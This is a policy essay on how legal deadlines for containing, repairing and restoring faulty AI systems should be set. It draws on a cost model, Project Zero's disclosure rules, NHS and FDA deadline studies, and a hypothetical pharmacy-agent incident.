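A restoration deadline must set a specific time limit. The proposed American rule for hospitals would allow 72 hours, and payment systems plan for two hours. A simple cost model can show what the right limit for an AI system depends on and who is likely to get it wrong without a rule, but it cannot determine the limit itself.

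### What another hour offline is worth

Take a system that its operator has already switched off. Let h be the cost of each hour of outage, R the cost of a recurrence, and p(t) the chance that the cause is still there after t hours of work. If the operator restarts after t hours, the expected cost is

C(t) = ht + p(t)R

The outage gets more expensive with time, while the risk of a recurrence falls. Suppose that each hour of work removes the same fraction k of the remaining risk, so that p(t) = p0·exp(−kt), where p0 is the chance that the cause would survive an immediate restart. One more hour offline then costs h and saves about k·p(t)·R. The operator should keep working as long as the saving is larger, and restart when the two are equal:

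t = ln(k·p0·R/h)/k

As an invented example, suppose p0 is 0.6, k is 0.05 per hour, R is $20 million and h is $100,000. At that value of k, the remaining risk halves about every 14 hours.

| Hours before restart | Cost of outage | Chance that the cause remains | Expected cost of recurrence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 60% | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| 8 | $0.8 million | 40% | $8.0 million | $8.8 million |
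| 24 | $2.4 million | 18% | $3.6 million | $6.0 million |
| 36 | $3.6 million | 10% | $2.0 million | $5.6 million |
| 48 | $4.8 million | 5% | $1.1 million | $5.9 million |
| 72 | $7.2 million | 2% | $0.3 million | $7.5 million |

The best time to restart is at about 36 hours. Restarting 12 hours late is slightly better than restarting 12 hours early, and the difference grows as the timing error gets larger.

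The best restart time depends heavily on the inputs. If a recurrence would cost $200 million, the best time is 82 hours. If each hour of outage costs $1 million, as it might in a hospital, the operator should restart immediately, because even the first hour of work saves only $600,000. A single statutory deadline would be badly wrong for one of these operators.

At the best time, the chance that the cause remains is always h/(kR), or 10% in the main example, whatever p0 was. A harder fault takes longer to reach that level, which is an argument for writing the standard in terms of evidence and letting the time vary. Nobody can measure the remaining chance exactly, and real investigations don't progress as smoothly as the formula assumes. The furniture shop's staff learned almost nothing for two days and then found the sofa manual. If the investigators are looking in the wrong place, k is close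 to zero and waiting achieves little.

### Who pays for a mistake

The model includes everyone's costs, but an operator will mostly count its own. Suppose the operator pays for the whole outage but only a quarter of the harm from a recurrence, because the rest falls on customers or strangers. With R at $5 million, the best time for the operator is about eight hours. That would raise the total cost to everyone from $5.6 million to $8.8 million, and the operator would hurry even without a deadline.

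An operator that bears only a tenth of the outage's cost has an incentive to wait too long. It would wait 82 hours, for a total cost of about $8.4 million. A restoration deadline of about 36 hours would help in this case, because the people without the service cannot make the operator hurry.

Software vendors have often been in a similar position when somebody reports a flaw, because their customers suffer most of the attacks. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a vendor and a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret. It concludes that the vendor will patch later than is best for society unless the public body shortens that period. A driverless-taxi company loses fares every day its cars are off the freeway, so the danger is more likely to be that it restarts too early.

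### When the faulty system is still running

Now suppose the system is still running and doing $500,000 of damage an hour. The investigation takes as long as before, but the operator can choose when to switch the system off. Downtime costs $100,000 an hour, so each hour of delay in switching it off wastes $400,000. A 24-hour delay wastes $9.6 million, more than the total cost of the best response in the first example.

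An operator can contain an incident before diagnosing it, so the containment deadline should be about as short as the operator can physically manage while preserving evidence. The decision to restore the system still depends on evidence that the cause is gone. If that took 36 hours to establish, a rule giving the operator 24 hours to "resolve" the incident would allow nearly a day of avoidable damage and then force a restart 12 hours too soon.

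Switching off an AI system isn't justified if the outage does more harm than the fault. A program that misjudges one emergency call in 10,000 may still be safer than tired dispatchers, so a containment rule needs an exception for such cases.

Partial containment can be better than either choice. If a workaround cuts the cost of the outage to $25,000 an hour while still stopping all the harm, the best time to restart moves from 36 hours to 64, which gives investigators more time, and the total cost falls from $5.6 million to $2.1 million.

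### The case for a fixed date

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has used a fixed deadline for more than a decade. It gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch, then publishes the details of the flaw whether or not a patch exists. Before the team existed, Google's researchers let vendors choose the date, and many fixes took over six months while some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws under the 90-day policy.

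Project Zero compiled those figures itself, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. But independent evidence also suggests that pressure works. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that vendors were 137% more likely to patch a flaw because it was disclosed, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

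A date is also easy to enforce. An authority can see that a report is late without any expertise in machine learning, but it may need months to show that an investigation was careless. Project Zero says it has granted exceptional extensions to its deadlines only ten times in about 2,100 cases, which makes its threat to publish believable.

Inside a company, a legal date gives staff a reason to act that their managers can't easily overrule. An engineer who wants to shut down a profitable chatbot at midnight is in a stronger position if the law gives the company one hour. Gekker and colleagues list clear authority to take disruptive actions, such as disabling an application, among the conditions for effective AI incident response. (Their proposals on incident response contain no deadlines, but do include exercises and playbooks for each company in the supply chain.)

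In the model, a date of this kind may raise k by bringing more people to the work. If k rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the cost of the best response falls from $5.6 million to about $5.0 million.

### The case against a fixed date

The same date can lower k if investigators have to stop investigating to write reports. If they spend a fifth of their effort on reports, k falls to 0.04 and the cost rises to $6.4 million. England's National Health Service (NHS) seems to have had this problem for years.

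From 2015 to 2023, NHS England's Serious Incident Framework gave hospitals and other NHS organisations 60 working days to complete most investigations of serious harm to patients. For *Closing investigations*, Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six NHS organisations about working under the framework. The staff described a system organised around its deadlines. Managers counted open, closed and overdue cases, and one member of a patient safety team recalled that "it needs to be green", the colour for completed, was the priority. Inspectors also asked about late investigations. Some staff felt that the rush gave patients and families little chance to contribute.

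Many of the investigators also had full-time jobs, and some had no training. One organisation wrote 44 separate reports on pressure ulcers in a year, although the same five or six factors often explained the ulcers. Another had a list of 20 corrective actions and had not carried out most of them.

These are recollections, and the study has no comparison group of hospitals without a deadline. Poor training and too many mandatory investigations would have caused trouble even without a deadline. Still, the complaints match what the health service had already found. According to NHS Improvement's *The future of NHS patient safety investigations*, it began a consultation in March 2018 because organisations were struggling to meet the framework's expectations and the reports were generally poor. The deadline evidently did not guarantee good investigations, and it gave overseers something easier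 to measure than quality.

Approving a drug resembles restarting an AI system after an incident in that an official has to decide by a certain date whether the product is safe enough to use. A 1992 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) target dates for its reviews and tied some of its funding to meeting them. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals then clustered just before those dates. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth.

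Carpenter and colleagues then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a serious new warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They suggest that officials cut short the final discussions about labels and risks. They also point out that everyone sees a missed deadline at once, while the damage from a poor decision appears slowly, if at all.

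Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, dispute the result. They report data errors and missing variables, and find no robust or statistically significant link after correcting for them. The figure for withdrawals is particularly fragile because withdrawals are so rare. However, HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* describes a different study, of drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, which also found that drugs approved close to the deadline had more safety events later, at 1.9 times the rate of others. In that study, drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer safety events than others. Speed alone therefore doesn't seem to have been the problem, though the fastest reviews may have covered the drugs that were easiest to assess.

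Carpenter and colleagues concede that the deadlines may still have done more good than harm, since patients also suffer while they wait for a useful drug. Abolishing the deadlines might not have ended the rush either. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surged at the ends of months and in December, although no law required this. December alone accounted for about 20% of approvals, and the drugs approved then also had more adverse effects afterwards. An AI company with no legal deadline will still have quarterly targets, product launches and a chief executive who wants the system restored before the end of the year.

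Another objection is that an operator close to a deadline has a reason not to look for more damage, since anything it finds adds work that it can't finish in time. Good data on this are lacking. The three-day federal patching rule addresses the problem by requiring a search for intruders as part of the task, whereas a rule that requires only a repair leaves the search up to the operator.

### Five ways to write the rule

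| Design | A real rule that uses it | Whom it favours | How an operator can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed date | The NHS's 60 working days for an investigation | Overseers, and people waiting for an answer | Close the case on time with a thin report |
| Deadlines graded by risk | BOD 26-04, with limits from three days to the next upgrade | People exposed to the worst faults, and overstretched staff | Put the fault in a slower category |
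| Quick interim measure, lasting repair later | The North American power grid's patching standard | Operators that can't easily stop their systems | Let the interim measure become permanent |
| A date extended on evidence | Project Zero's 14-day grace period | Operators with hard faults who are making progress | Offer a promise as evidence, or plan on the extension from the start |
| Restoration on proof | US nuclear reactors after breaching a safety limit | People whom a recurrence would hurt | Describe the cause so narrowly that proof is easy |

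A fixed date works best when the task is the same size every time, so it suits reports. For repairs, much depends on the details of the rule, as Project Zero's policy shows. Until 2020, the team usually published a flaw as soon as the vendor had fixed it. A vendor that released a patch on day 20 therefore lost its remaining 70 days of secrecy, and attackers could study the published details for a way around the patch. Willis (2020), of Project Zero, wrote that vendors had too often been "papering over the cracks", and worried that pressure for speed might be making this worse.

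Project Zero responded with a one-year trial in which it published details of a flaw on day 90, regardless of when the patch arrived. A vendor that patched quickly could use the remaining time to look for the root cause and similar flaws. If the patch proved incomplete, Project Zero would add the details to the existing report without setting a new deadline, so an incomplete patch no longer gave the vendor extra time.

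In 2021 the team switched to publishing 30 days after the patch. A vendor that releases a patch on day 20 therefore has until day 50, which is less time than the trial allowed but better than none. The team's 2022 count of exploited flaws showed that incomplete patches were still a problem.

Setting deadlines by risk avoids treating a trivial fault like a lethal one, but the deadlines then depend heavily on who assesses the risk. Under BOD 26-04, each agency judges for itself whether outsiders can reach a system. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* adds that an agency may find other parts of the assessment hard to verify, and warns that companies could mistake the timetable for one that suits every organisation. The timetable would suit AI repairs particularly badly, because the three-day limit assumes that a patch already exists.

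The power grid can't always stop for repairs, so its patching rule separates protection from a permanent fix. The rule is *CIP-007-6*, a cybersecurity standard from NERC, the body that oversees reliability on the North American grid. Companies check for new patches at least every 35 days, then either install those that apply or write a "mitigation plan", with its own deadline, for reducing the risk in the meantime, according to Texas RE's *Security Patch Management*.

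According to the consultant Tom Alrich (2017), one company hoped such a plan could just explain why it was not installing the patch yet and name a later date. Its auditor said no, and a second auditor agreed that the plan must cover how the company will deal with the flaw as well as when. The company's own senior manager can still approve an extension, which is a weakness. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) warns that auditors may look closely at repeated or long extensions, but they would do so only after the delay had happened.

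Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor can't extend its own deadline, but it can ask for up to 14 more days only if it will have a patch ready within that time. This condition is easy to check by seeing whether the patch arrives. Of 1,927 flaws reported since the extension was introduced, vendors fixed 85% within 90 days and another 12% during the extra 14 days. Some of the vendors that used the extra time probably needed it, and others may have treated day 104 as the real deadline.

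For an AI fault, "we expect to finish in two weeks" is weaker evidence, since the operator may not know the cause. An authority could instead ask which causes the operator has ruled out, what its tests have shown so far, and for proof that the interim measure is working. The health service's proposals for reforming its investigations took a similar approach. According to Healthcare Conferences UK, they replaced the strict 60-day limit with timeframes from an investigation plan, agreed where possible with the patients and families affected. Families are good judges of an extension because they have a strong interest in an answer that is both prompt and correct.

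The reactor rule sets no date for returning to service. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review what happened, and record the cause and the basis for its corrective action. The operator may not restart the reactor until the Commission authorises it, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. California's ban on driverless Waymo cars on freeways works in much the same way.

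This design best protects against restoring systems too early, but it is also the most expensive if the regulator is slow. A regulator gets the blame for a recurrence but bears none of the outage's costs, so it has a reason to keep asking for more evidence. It also needs staff who can judge that evidence, and few AI regulators have as much experience as nuclear regulators. The design therefore suits the few AI systems where a repeat incident could kill many people better than it suits low-risk systems, such as those used by a furniture shop.

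### A model clause

These designs work better together because each stage of a response has different needs. The clause below sets fixed deadlines for containment and reporting, sets an extendable deadline for repair, and requires proof before restoration. Its numbers are examples that a drafter would adjust to the system.

> (1) An operator must stop serious harm from its AI system within one hour of having reason to suspect it. If stopping the system would endanger people, the operator must reduce the harm as far as it can. It must keep someone on duty with authority to act, and save a copy of the system and its logs. (2) Within 72 hours, the operator must tell the authority what it knows, what it does not know and any interim measures it has taken. It may correct honest mistakes later without penalty. (3) Within 14 days, the operator must show that it has removed the cause, or file a plan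 that explains how its interim measures protect people and when it will finish. Only the authority may extend the plan, on evidence of progress. (4) The operator may restore full service only after someone who neither made the repair nor promised a date confirms that the faulty version fails a set of tests that the repaired version passes, and that staff have searched connected systems for further damage. If a recurrence could kill someone, the authority must also agree, and must answer within three working days. No contract may penalise the operator for this delay. (5) If people's safety depends on the service, the operator must provide a substitute within four hours of stopping the system. (6) If the same failure returns within a year, the authority reopens the original case and the operator gets no new period for repair.

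The third paragraph is based on the grid's mitigation plan, except that the company's own manager cannot approve extensions. The fifth sets a deadline for restoring the service, which staff can meet by doing the work by hand while the AI system stays off. The sixth is based on how Project Zero treats incomplete patches.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen and colleagues also suggest putting some drugs approved during a rush into a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. An authority could likewise hold restarts for a second review when operators propose them just before a holiday or the end of a quarter.

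### Trying the clause on a pharmacy chain

In a hypothetical case, a chain of 300 pharmacies uses an AI agent to approve repeat prescriptions. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, a pharmacist notices that the agent has approved a blood thinner at twice the patient's usual dose, which could cause fatal bleeding.

By 9:40 the duty manager has turned off the agent's ability to approve anything. Pharmacists start checking repeat prescriptions by hand, so the substitute is in place well within four hours. Queues grow, and some customers have to come back the next day.

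On Wednesday night the engineers trace the fault to an update installed on Saturday, which misreads "half a tablet" as "one tablet". They correct it, and the agent handles all the affected prescriptions properly. The supplier's contract with the chain promises to end any outage within 48 hours, which would mean by 9 a.m. on Thursday. With only that contract to guide them, the chain and its supplier would probably restart the agent on time and believe they had done a good job.

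Under the clause, a pharmacist from another department has to check the repair first. Saturday's version fails her tests, and the corrected one passes. She then asks what else the agent did over those three days, and the staff discover that it saved the doubled doses in 212 patients' records. Because the repaired agent reads those records correctly, as full tablets, it would have kept approving the wrong dose.

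In its report on Friday morning, the chain includes the 212 records and admits that staff are still searching for others. Staff finish correcting the records and calling the patients on Monday, and send the evidence to the authority that afternoon. The authority has until Thursday to answer. If it agrees that day, the agent will have been off for nine days, about a week longer than the contract allowed.

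That week still causes problems, though the clause reduces them. Pharmacists checking repeat prescriptions all day have less time for everything else, and tired people make dosing mistakes too. If the queues became dangerous, the chain could ask the authority to let the agent handle skin creams and other low-risk products first, but the clause as written covers only full service, and its wording should make that clearer.

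The clause also does not cover the three days before anyone noticed the error, because its first deadline starts only when someone suspects a problem. It relies on staff searching connected systems thoroughly. If they had searched the ordering and billing software but overlooked the patients' records, the reviewer could have signed in good faith, and the authority might have agreed to the restart. When the wrong doses came back, the sixth paragraph would at least prevent the chain from filing them as a new incident with another 14 days to repair it.
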